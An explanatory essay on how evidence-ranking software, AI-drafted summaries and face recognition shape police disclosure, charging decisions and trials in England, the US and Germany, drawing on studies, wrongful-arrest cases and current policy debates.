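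Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), researchers assigned cases over 30 months, and one judge handled them all. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

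| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but the judge still rejected it in about a quarter of cases. The overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

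The judge's decisions did not become significantly more accurate. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved without that condition, but random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups. They also estimated that always following the tool would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, particularly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended. The judge was therefore right not to defer completely, though a result from one judge in one county is weak evidence about judges in general.

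Virginia introduced risk scores into sentencing in the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders who scored just above and just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. People with nearly identical scores should otherwise be similar, so a sharp difference in sentencing between the two groups probably comes from the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

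The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for an alternative received one. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac took this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful, and they found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

Judges had their own reasons for departing from the scores. Young offenders tend to score as high risk, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but the actual increase was four points. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found that judges departed from recommendations systematically, which suggested that they had aims besides preventing crime.

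Human discretion does not always correct a tool's faults. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. People who often overrule a tool are making their own decisions, but those decisions are not necessarily better.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of mostly American research, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. It found that decision-makers often overrule the tools, but found little evidence about when overruling helps. Judges may be cautious partly because the tools are only moderately accurate. In studies of six pretrial tools, someone who went on to have the predicted outcome had a higher risk score than someone who did not about 64% to 73% of the time,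 compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why this may not apply to unread messages

A judge who rejects a risk score has usually heard from the lawyers and knows what the defendant is accused of, so she has her own grounds for disagreeing. But an officer who doubts the software's ranking in general has no grounds for thinking it ranked a particular message too low until he has found and opened that message.

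Disagreeing with the software also takes more work for an officer than for a judge. A judge can choose release instead of cash bail in the same hearing, while an officer who doubts that the low-ranked material is unimportant may have to spend days reading it. Even if the officer is as independent-minded as the judge, he has a much stronger reason to accept the ranking and stop reading.

Officers may also learn to trust a ranking for the wrong reasons. An officer who reads batch after batch of messages about drug sales learns that the software is good at finding such messages, but he doesn't find out what it has missed. Judges, by contrast, sometimes hear that a person they released has committed another crime. So the decline that Stevenson and Doleac saw in Virginia might not happen with evidence ranking, and trust could grow instead.

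Reviewers who reject many of the items that software selects may not appear to defer to it, but they still miss the relevant items it discards. In the example of a million documents, reviewers read 60,000 and rejected 52,000 of them, but never saw the 2,000 relevant documents in the discard pile.

The reviewers in the opioid study rejected many documents that the expert accepted, so they were not simply accepting whatever the software ranked first. But the study compared methods of review and did not test whether seeing the ranking changed anyone's judgment.

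In Sudhakaran and Kshetri's comparison of ChatGPT with forensic investigators, ChatGPT wrongly identified harmless computer processes as malicious and named attackers on the basis of email headers that anyone could have forged. Investigators working on the same material avoided these mistakes. But they were doing their own analysis and then checking ChatGPT's work for errors, so this study, too, leaves open what a busy investigator would do if they saw the software's report first.

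A direct test would give investigators the same phone, containing a few messages that help the suspect, and randomly vary where the software ranked those messages. Some investigators would receive them near the top, some below a suggested cut-off and some in date order with no ranking. All could search further. How many of these messages each group found would show how much ranking helps, how much it harms and whether people look beyond it.

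### What might make people check more?

Warnings are easy to give but are probably one of the weakest precautions. The EU's AI Act relies partly on making users aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness deals with causes such as the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. An officer who knows about automation bias still cannot see relevant messages that the software has not put in front of them. Holding people accountable for results may work better. In a later flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Applied to disclosure, this would mean holding officers accountable for the quality of the search as well as for finishing the batch on time.

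In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept software's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Their tasks included questions from a law school admission test. A written reason for marking a message irrelevant might have the same effect on officers. Showing them which subjects, people and dates are common in the discard pile would be more useful, since an unfamiliar name could prompt a new search.

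Officers could also record their own judgment before they see the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the software afterwards, whether the software was right or wrong, so the method does not necessarily make people more accurate. In a criminal case, an officer could label a sample of messages before seeing their scores, or read a few original chats and then compare them with the software's summaries, which would reveal some of the summaries' omissions.

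Shuffling the list is easy, but Dror and Wertheim did not think their results were enough to recommend it for fingerprints. A ranking contains useful information, and hiding it might cause more mistakes than it prevents. Their experiment with scrambled candidates does not show whether it would, because examiners still saw a list with scores beside the prints and could have assumed that its order meant something. Shuffling all 60,000 messages on a phone would destroy the benefit of ranking them, but shuffling the 1,000 within a batch seems more sensible, since an officer who will read them all loses little by not knowing which scored highest.

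More time would probably help, since quick comparisons were linked to missed fingerprints, but how reviewers spend it also matters. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading messages is a different task, but the later batches of a ranked review also contain very few relevant items, and reviewers reach them when they are tired and expect to find nothing. A team could give those batches to someone fresh or mix in messages from higher up the list.

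Planted test items can measure errors of omission directly. Airport screeners see images of fictional weapons among the real bags for this reason, and Sunde and Dror recommend blind tests with fake cases for digital examiners. In the cocaine case, a colleague could add 20 invented messages to a working copy of the phone's data, each suggesting that somebody else was using the phone. If the review found 12 of them, the best estimate would be that it finds 60% of such messages, although with only 20 test messages the true figure could plausibly be between 36% and 81%.

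The colleague could then check what happened to the other eight. The team should change the search if the software had ranked them below the cut-off, or the instructions if officers had opened them and marked them irrelevant. The test would cover only the defences that somebody had thought of, and invented messages might be easier to find than real ones. The team would also need to label the test copy and keep it separate from the evidence, so that no invented message reached a schedule or a courtroom.

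## How do rankings and summaries affect the decision to charge?

Rankings and summaries affect charging mainly by determining what evidence the prosecutor knows about. A prosecutor reads a file that the police have put together and rarely searches the suspect's phone herself. In the invented cocaine case, the file might contain the 200 messages about sales, a short account of the suspect's interview and one line in a schedule covering nearly everything else on the phone. Charging the man would be reasonable on that file, but the dozen messages about his cousin might have changed her mind.

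### What does a charging prosecutor have to decide?

Prosecutors in England and Wales apply the Full Code Test, set out in the CPS's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*. At the evidential stage, they ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that an objective and reasonable court, properly directed on the law, would be more likely than not to convict. This is a lower standard than the jury's, which is to be sure of guilt. Prosecutors must consider how reliable the evidence is, what the defence is likely to be and whether any other material could affect the result.

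If the case passes, the prosecutor decides whether a prosecution is in the public interest, based on factors such as the harm done and the suspect's age and culpability. Unread messages can affect this decision too. If the phone also held threats from a supplier who was forcing the man to sell, the threats might not give him a complete defence, but they would make him much less culpable.

Prosecutors should normally wait until the police have finished all reasonable lines of inquiry before deciding whether to charge, unless the remaining ones are unlikely to change the decision. A ranking can make an inquiry look finished too soon. For example, an officer who finds nothing new about drugs in several batches of material from a phone could honestly report that the examination of the phone is complete.

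In some serious cases, where the suspect is too great a risk to release on bail, prosecutors can instead use the Threshold Test, which lets them charge on reasonable suspicion if they expect enough further evidence to arrive. The police can usually hold someone for 24 hours before charge, or up to 96 in serious cases if a court agrees. Nobody could read 60,000 messages in that time, so most of what the prosecutor knows about the phone may come from a quick ranking.

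The constitutional minimum for a criminal charge in the United States is probable cause, which requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the offence. In many places the police file the first charge themselves, or obtain an arrest warrant by giving a judge a sworn written statement, and a prosecutor reviews the case later. Professional standards are stricter. The American Bar Association advises prosecutors to charge only if they also reasonably believe that the admissible evidence will prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and that the charge serves the interests of justice. The *Justice Manual* requires federal prosecutors to believe that the evidence will probably be sufficient to obtain and sustain a conviction.

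A federal prosecutor usually takes a serious charge to a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Williams* (1992) that prosecutors don't have to show the grand jury evidence that helps the accused. Justice Department policy requires them to present such evidence if it is substantial and they are "personally aware" of it. The policy therefore doesn't apply to messages that help the accused if the prosecutor doesn't know about them because software ranked them below the cut-off.

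### From the phone to the charging file

The dozen messages can drop out at six points before the prosecutor makes her decision.

| Step | What happens in the cocaine case | How the evidence about the cousin drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the phone | Software extracts messages from the apps it supports | The cousin used an app that the software cannot read |
| Ranking | Messages about sales come first | The cousin's messages fall below the cut-off |
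| Choosing exhibits | An officer picks the clearest messages | She opens one from the cousin and takes it for family chat |
| Summarising the interview | Software shortens a 40-minute recording | "My cousin has it at weekends" becomes "denies the offence" |
| Writing the case summary | An officer reports 200 messages about sales on "the suspect's phone" | The phrase implies that the suspect wrote them |
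| Listing unused material | The other messages become a single entry | The prosecutor has no reason to ask about them |

Everyone in this sequence can be honest and follow the rules. The prosecutor receives a tidy file, cannot see most of the choices behind it, and may not know that software ranked or wrote any of it.

The interview summary could do more damage than the ranking. If the prosecutor knew that the man had blamed his cousin, she could ask for a search on the cousin's name, and an officer could find the messages in minutes. So when a summary includes only a suspect's denial, listening to the recording may be a better use of her time than sampling his messages.

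### When a ranked list leads to an arrest

The best-documented cases of a ranked list leading to a wrongful charge involve face recognition. The software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database and returns a list of possible matches. A detective chooses one and often puts that person's photo in a line-up. If a witness picks it, the detective can tell a judge or prosecutor that a witness has identified the suspect, which sounds like evidence independent of the software.

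When face recognition software has found the suspect, a witness's identification is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the software has already searched for somebody who looks like the offender. If a system wrongly matches one face in a million, searching ten million photos would produce about ten innocent lookalikes. A witness who sees one of them in a lineup with five people chosen in the ordinary way will tend to pick the lookalike.

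In several cases the police already held evidence against the match or could easily have obtained it.

| Person arrested | Evidence against the match | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Fingerprints and DNA pointing to somebody else; a receipt from a shop 30 miles away | The police held the first; Parks had the second |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | The "witness" had not seen the theft, only a video of it | The police knew this |
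| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, 2021 | Footage of detectives steering the injured victim towards his photo | On a police body camera |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | About eight inches taller than the man the victim described; phone data placing him miles away | The police had the description and could have checked the phone |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Bank records showing her in Tennessee at the time of frauds in North Dakota | At her bank |

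The mistakes did harm even where prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Gatlin spent more than a year in jail and Lipps more than five months. Parks, who had earlier convictions and feared a long sentence, told the New York Times that he had considered pleading guilty. If he had done so, the fingerprints would probably have stayed in a police file and nobody would count his case as a mistake.

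These cases came to light because the accused could show that they were innocent, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a software match without finding any independent evidence against them. Human errors also contributed to every case in the table. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped to represent Robert Williams, his photo was ninth on the list of candidates, so the detectives were not simply deferring to the software's top match.

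Courts do not always treat an arrest that follows a face-recognition match as unlawful. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking after face recognition had matched her and the victim had then picked her from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the robber as pregnant. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for the detective because Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. A prosecutor who applied the American Bar Association's charging standard would have needed a better explanation for why nobody had mentioned a pregnancy.

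Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match or on a line-up that followed directly from one. The same rule is sensible for other kinds of ranking. An officer who finds drug slang by searching a phone has learned something, but a second officer who reads the same results and agrees adds no independent evidence.

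### What is known about the Derbyshire detective

*Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (Police Professional, 15 June 2026) quoted the Derbyshire force's announcement that it was investigating a detective for suspected perverting the course of justice, after the alleged use of AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". The force did not describe the material.

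Most of the detail comes from a Financial Times report published three days later. Goargula AI News (2026), summarising it, attributes the allegations to a person familiar with the matter. The detective allegedly asked for victim impact statements and briefings for prosecutors that favoured the outcomes police wanted. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, he allegedly told the software to make statements as powerful as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. Several rape convictions are reportedly under review, but the CPS has not disclosed how many.

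*Policing / Predictive policing*, from the civil liberties group Liberty, presents part of this as fact, but nobody has established it. In late August, Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) still described the detective as under investigation, and no court appears to have found that an AI-written briefing misled a prosecutor.

If the allegations are true, better software would not have solved the problem, because the software used followed the officer's instructions. Requiring him to check the output would not have helped either, since he would have been checking for the result he had asked for. A prosecutor could have detected the slant only by comparing the briefing with the interviews and messages it was based on.

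The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is also investigating a Derbyshire detective, but has not said whether it is the same person. According to the IOPC (2026), the officer is alleged to have used AI to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions, and to have entered sensitive case data. In May 2025 the force had authorised Microsoft Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. It is hard to see how an officer could usefully summarise a rape case without entering such data. The force referred the matter to the IOPC on 23 June 2026, and the investigation began in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026).

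In October, the IOPC (2026) warned police chiefs that staff could accidentally commit misconduct if their forces did not explain which uses of AI they allowed. It was conducting two independent investigations into alleged misconduct involving AI and knew of others that forces were handling themselves.

### What did the police pause?

The national instruction to pause was narrower than some headlines implied, and it came to light before the Derbyshire investigation did. By 6 June 2026, Infobae's *Piden a la policía en Inglaterra y Gales que no use la* (2026) had reported on a Financial Times interview with Alex Murray, head of PoliceAI, a national centre that formally launched four days later. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI* reports that Murray had told "some" forces to stop using AI to turn interviews into statements. IBTimes UK's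 *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* describes a broader halt, in which forces across England and Wales had to stop using AI for court statements and other criminal justice tasks. Murray was also worried about AI-written disclosure schedules, but he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI.

Murray still supported using AI to search CCTV footage and find child abuse material. Treating search tools differently from drafting tools is reasonable if somebody watches the footage the software selects, because searching leaves the recording unchanged, whereas a drafting tool can change what a witness appears to have said. But a search tool can leave out footage that clears a suspect, and Murray's pause did not address that problem.

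He also said that tools in criminal justice must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". That is a standard for deciding whether somebody is guilty, and a force cannot use it to decide how many omissions per hundred summaries to accept.

The UK government was meanwhile encouraging related uses. Its *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, published on 9 June, lists summarising documents and transcribing witness statements among "back-office tasks". That label is misleading when the summary is of an interview and goes to a prosecutor deciding whether to charge.

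August articles about the pause seem to refer to the June instruction, not a new one. In one of them, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, the computing lecturer Thorne argues that a person who merely finds an AI draft plausible has not really checked it. Comparing each important claim with the original evidence uses up some of the time the software saved, but he thinks this may be necessary.

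### What can prosecutors require?

Rowe reports in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says* that the CPS does not use AI for legal decisions or to determine charging outcomes. That policy leaves the final decision with a person but does not control how the police prepare the file.

Police chiefs and the CPS have developed a Joint Operating Procedure for AI in investigations, which could help. When they seek a charging decision, the police should at least tell the prosecutor which parts of the file the software selected or wrote, what instructions officers gave it and how much material nobody read, so that she knows which summaries to check first.

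A policy of human review can fail even when checking is easy. The CPS cited two cases that did not exist, according to a postscript to Mr Justice Sweeting's judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026). The CPS thought AI had probably invented them and blamed its lawyer for not checking. The citations also appeared in a second document, and nobody noticed the error when another judge gave permission to appeal. Eventually the CPS's own junior barrister and the other side's lawyers each looked for the cases and could not find them.

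Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the court was also concerned about AI-assisted summaries of evidence. The postscript deals only with the false citations, which Sweeting said had no effect on his judgment. The case is therefore weak authority on evidence summaries, but it shows how little checking a formal document may receive.

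In Salt Lake County, Utah, software transcribes body-camera video and flags the moments that may matter, and District Attorney Sim Gill has prosecutors watch those moments themselves. Five officers who attend a 45-minute incident could produce nearly four hours of video, he told KSL (2026), a local broadcaster. Watching the video protects the accused against an invented or misquoted remark. But if the software flags 20 minutes, a remark that helps the accused may be in the other 205 minutes.

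The same is true of an example that Mike Holley, a district attorney in Texas, gave the broadcaster. His office used AI to search a convicted child abuser's Snapchat records for conversations with people who said they were children. Prosecutors checked the results against the original records before showing them to the sentencing judge. That was a good check for a narrow search, but it would not be enough before charge, when the prosecutor also needs to know about conversations that the search was not designed to find.

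In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. It had seen an otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Fair and Just Prosecution, a reform group, later warned that small errors can have large legal consequences. *Fair and Just Prosecution Warns AI in Law Enforcement May Breach Constitution* (Li, 2025) describes an example in which an officer sees drugs in plain view in a car, but the AI report records them as being in the glove box, which makes a lawful search look unlawful.

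Refusing AI-drafted reports makes officers write down what they remember, and the rule is easy to explain. It is harder to enforce, because an AI draft may look like any other report. It also doesn't address ranking, since an officer could write the whole report herself after reading only the messages that software had put first.

Gill accepts AI drafts if officers disclose them and check them personally, though he did not point to a written policy. Since January 2026, California law has gone further, requiring police to disclose the use of AI in a report and keep the first AI draft, so a prosecutor can see what the officer corrected. An officer who changed nothing in fifty consecutive reports may be using the software very well or may have stopped reading the drafts. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) describes a police lawyer's concern that officers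 check less carefully after dozens of seemingly accurate drafts.

Checking also takes skill. Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, warns in a report that officers may never learn the language of drug dealing if software does all the reading (LBC, *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*). She wants newer officers to keep doing some of the reading themselves.

### Can software find weak cases earlier?

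There are good reasons to use software to check files before charge. A weak case can keep an innocent person under suspicion for months and take up a lot of police time. Saving even a tenth of the hours that the Home Office estimated police spend on cases ending in no further action would free about 30 officers, minus the time police spent on false alarms.

Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, describes in an essay on Practice Source a system that would read new files overnight. It might detect that a report mentions surveillance footage nobody has attached, or that a witness's account conflicts with the physical evidence. Holley's office already uses a simpler version, which compares draft warrant applications with the original reports and catches mistakes such as transposed digits in an IP address.

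Shanghai has tried this on a larger scale. Its courts developed the "206" system with the technology company iFlytek and began using it in 2017. Police upload case documents, and the software compares them with a list of the evidence expected for that type of crime. It can flag a missing signature, a missing forensic report or conflicting statements. Prosecutors and judges can use the same system later. Chinese officials promoted it as a way to prevent wrongful convictions. Catching a flawed case before trial is very important because Chinese courts convict more than 99% of defendants.

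Some of the face-recognition arrests suggest that file-checking could help. Software that compared Trevis Williams's details with the victim's description would have found the difference in height. It might also have flagged the question of where Robert Williams's supposed witness was during the theft. The fingerprint evidence in Parks's case would have been harder to catch unless the software had access to the laboratory results. Nobody had obtained Lipps's bank records, but software could have suggested getting them.

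The checker would help the man in the cocaine case less if it read only the file, because the 200 messages, the phone and a summary of the interview would look complete. Much would depend on how it described any gap. If it flagged that the file doesn't show who was using the phone on the weekends in question, an officer might find the cousin. If it flagged a need for more evidence linking the phone to the suspect, she might add that he had it in his pocket when police arrested him. That would make the file look stronger, although it is weak evidence of who had the phone on earlier weekends.

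A checklist of the evidence needed for a conviction, like the one in the 206 system, is more likely to produce the second kind of request. The checklist needs separate entries for things that would weaken the case, such as an untested alibi or another person with access to the phone.

Police in England and Wales may adopt such tools before anybody knows whether they find weak cases. According to Thorne, PoliceAI is starting pilots in 2026 of tools that prepare and quality-check case files and plans to roll them out nationally in 2027, partly to speed up charging decisions. The College of Policing (2026) plans to evaluate somewhat different AI tools, for digital investigation, but by June it had not chosen which police forces would take part. Speed is easy to measure, but charging could also get faster because files leave out awkward facts. The pilots should therefore count how many cases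 prosecutors drop after charge because of evidence that the police already held.

### Should software recommend the charge?

Some lawyers would also let software make recommendations about charging. *Prosecutors and AI* (Losey, 2024) suggests that statistical recommendations could make charging more objective, provided that prosecutors do not rely on them too heavily. In 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had built a tool on top of the 206 system and trained it on more than 17,000 past cases. The tool could reportedly choose charges for eight common crimes with 97% accuracy.

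That figure apparently measures how often the software agreed with the charges in real cases. If prosecutors had charged people on incomplete files, the figure would count the same mistakes by the software as correct. The software could learn from acquittals, but China has very few, and in any country a charge that should never have been brought may end in a guilty plea instead.

Schlegel worries that supervisors may start to ask a prosecutor why she overrides the system so often, particularly when it has supplied a tidy summary and she has only a doubt. The judges in Virginia often departed from the risk scores, but they had more independence than a junior prosecutor with a full caseload.

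California requires a procedure that could reduce this pressure. Since 2025, its prosecutors have had to make a first charging assessment from reports with information about race removed (software can do this), then review the complete reports and evidence. They must record any change between the two decisions. An office that used AI summaries could similarly ask prosecutors for a provisional decision based on the summary and a final one after they had read the main sources. Supervisors would then expect some decisions to change, and would learn which summaries had been misleading.

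Gill says his office would not delegate charging decisions to AI. Holley objects to software deciding on its own whether to dismiss charges, offer a plea deal or divert a case from prosecution. His objection does not rule out software making recommendations that a prosecutor can reject. He compares a teenager who steals a tie for a job interview with somebody who steals one for the thrill. The right response probably differs, even though the offence may be the same. Software could take the interview into account if it appeared in the file, but the officer may have recorded only the theft and the price of the tie.

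## What must a court weigh for itself before it convicts?

If the prosecutor in the cocaine case charges the man without knowing about his cousin's messages because nobody has opened them, the court will probably not hear about them either. Judges and jurors must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves guilt. They may notice that something is missing, but they can weigh only the evidence that reaches them.

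### What can a party-led court do about a gap?

In March 2026 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister for England and Wales, told MPs that the prosecution and the defence decide what evidence to put forward in a criminal trial, according to Westminster Brief's *Automated Enforcement Technology* (2026). English judges can question witnesses but rarely use their power to call them, and they have no investigators of their own. Jurors can send the judge questions, though courts hardly ever admit new evidence once the jury has begun to deliberate. Judges also commonly direct jurors not to speculate about evidence they have not heard. This protects both sides from guesswork, but it also means jurors are not supposed to wonder about the other 59,800 messages on the phone.

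A gap can still help the defendant, because the prosecution has to prove its case. The 200 messages about sales prove that somebody used the phone to sell cocaine. The jury must also be sure that the man was that person, and owning the phone does not prove that he was. His lawyer could ask the officer who had the phone at weekends, and the jury could acquit if nobody had looked into it. The lawyer could make this argument without the cousin's messages, but it would be much weaker.

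Courts should be particularly careful when a witness says that a search found nothing. Suppose an officer testifies that the police searched the phone and saw no sign of another user. The value of this evidence depends on *d*, the chance that the search would have found at least one such message if there were any. For a juror who initially thinks it equally likely that the phone does or does not hold such messages, the probability that it does falls from 50% to:

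(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*)

If *d* is 90%, the result is about 9%, so the officer's evidence is quite strong. If *d* is only 25%, the result is about 43%, and the officer has told the jury very little. A search that looked only for drug sales could easily be this weak. Nobody expects jurors to do the arithmetic, but a lawyer can ask the officer what the search was designed to find.

Many defendants plead guilty and so never have a trial like this. After a guilty plea, neither an English judge nor a US federal judge would learn about the cousin. The English judge passes sentence without weighing the evidence of guilt. The US judge must find a factual basis for the plea, but the prosecutor's short account of the evidence is often enough.

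In October 2026 the UK government dropped its plans to limit jury trials, so almost all Crown Court cases will continue to have a jury, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). But Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases* reports that ministers still want judges to try long and complex fraud cases alone. Prosecutors are especially likely to use software to rank documents in these cases. Unlike jurors, a judge would have to give reasons for the verdict, so the defence could at least see which documents had mattered, although the judge could not discuss a document they had never seen.

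### Does a German court's duty to find the truth help?

Section 244(2) of the German Code of Criminal Procedure requires a trial court to take evidence on its own initiative, so the court cannot excuse a gap in the evidence by saying that neither side asked about it. If the man in the cocaine case told a German court that his cousin often borrowed the phone, the judges would probably have to call the cousin or order a search for messages between the two men, even if the defence lawyer had not thought of either.

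Under Section 261, the judges then reach their verdict according to their own free conviction, which they must draw from the whole of the hearing. "Free" means that no rule fixes the weight of a particular kind of evidence. The judges must still address all the important evidence they heard, and an appeal court can overturn a judgment that ignores an obvious point in the defendant's favour. The judges cannot convict on material in the case file that nobody introduced at the hearing.

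These duties guard against missing evidence that software ranked low, but only if something alerts the judges to it. German appeal courts ask whether the circumstances known to the trial court should have prompted it to look further. Suppose the police write in their report that the phone held 60,000 messages, that software ranked them by their connection to drug dealing and that officers read the top 4,000. A careful judge could ask what the other 56,000 contain. If the police write only that officers "evaluated" the phone and attach 200 messages, the judge has little reason to ask about the rest.

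The defence can also apply for the court to take particular evidence, and the court can refuse only on grounds listed in the Code. But a formal application has to name a specific fact and the evidence that would prove it. "Messages from the cousin in this app will show that he had the phone on 14 March" would probably qualify. A request to search the whole phone for anything helpful is too general to be a formal application, so the court would have to act on it only if its general duty under section 244(2) required a wider search.

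A one-sided file may also affect how judges see the case before the trial starts. In experiments that the German law professor Bernd Schünemann described in 2000, judges who had read the file were more likely to convict than judges who had not. If software shaped the file, it could influence which questions the judge thinks to ask. German courts decide many less serious cases by penal order, a written conviction based on the file alone, which becomes final unless the defendant objects within two weeks.

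The German system is still somewhat safer than the English one against this kind of error, because a judge who sees a reason to search further must do so. In England the judge would usually leave the point to the defence.

### Why do admissibility rules miss ranking?

Rules of admissibility determine what evidence a court may hear. They mostly don't cover prioritisation, because the ranking used to select evidence is not usually evidence itself. The prosecution shows the jury a text message but not the relevance score that led an officer to it. If the defence objects, the judge will want to know who wrote the message and whether the copy is accurate. Every message in a badly skewed selection could pass that test. Nobody offers the messages that the ranking led officers to overlook, so admissibility rules never apply to them.

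Proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has this limit too. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid that requirement by offering a program's output without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a face recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such output.

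Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

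In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the proposal for now. It revised the text and planned a conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and give the other side advance notice. Although the draft defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a tool that predicts which messages are relevant, the rule would apply only when the evidence offered is itself "a product of artificial intelligence", which an ordinary text message is not. The rule would therefore not cover the normal use of "AI-assisted discovery tools", so Proskauer's claim that it would extend to them is too broad.

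The rule could apply when a party asks the court to rely on the tool's conclusions. A prosecutor might offer a chart in which software had classified 200 messages as drug deals, or call an officer to say that the software had found no sign of another user. The officer's testimony would matter more to the man in the cocaine case, since the jury would be treating the software's failure to find another user as evidence against him. A judge who required an expert could find out what the software had searched for. The prosecutor could avoid the rule by offering the 200 messages without mentioning the search.

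In England and Wales, by contrast, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains the history of this rule. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed that section on the advice of the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reforms. Now the party relying on the software has to prove that it was working only if the other side first shows that it may have been faulty.

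The Post Office scandal made this presumption notorious. Faults in the Horizon accounting software created false shortfalls at branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters who ran those branches. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. It also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who argues that the Law Commission wrongly believed most computer errors would be obvious to the person using the machine. An item that a ranking leaves out is even harder to notice, because the screen shows no error.

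In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed replacing it with a requirement that courts be reasonably satisfied of the reliability of computer evidence, unless nobody disputed it or nobody reasonably could. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had the impression after a meeting that the minister preferred to change court rules instead. The presumption therefore appears to survive. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included possible rules to make parties comply better with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, which is a more modest change.

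The Ministry of Justice's proposed reform would probably not help with a skewed selection of messages. It would cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but exclude text messages, emails and phone extraction reports because a device merely records them. This boundary is sensible for testing accuracy, since nobody doubts that the phone recorded the 200 messages correctly. A relevance score or an AI summary might fall within the reform, but only if a party relied on it in court.

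The Post Office cases also depended on a failure that no admissibility rule would have fixed. The Post Office knew of faults in Horizon and did not tell the people it was prosecuting. The government blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025). It acknowledged that a different presumption could not stop a party from misleading the court, though it might make it easier for defendants to question the evidence. This seems right, and unread evidence is even harder to deal with because the prosecution does not know what it has failed to disclose.

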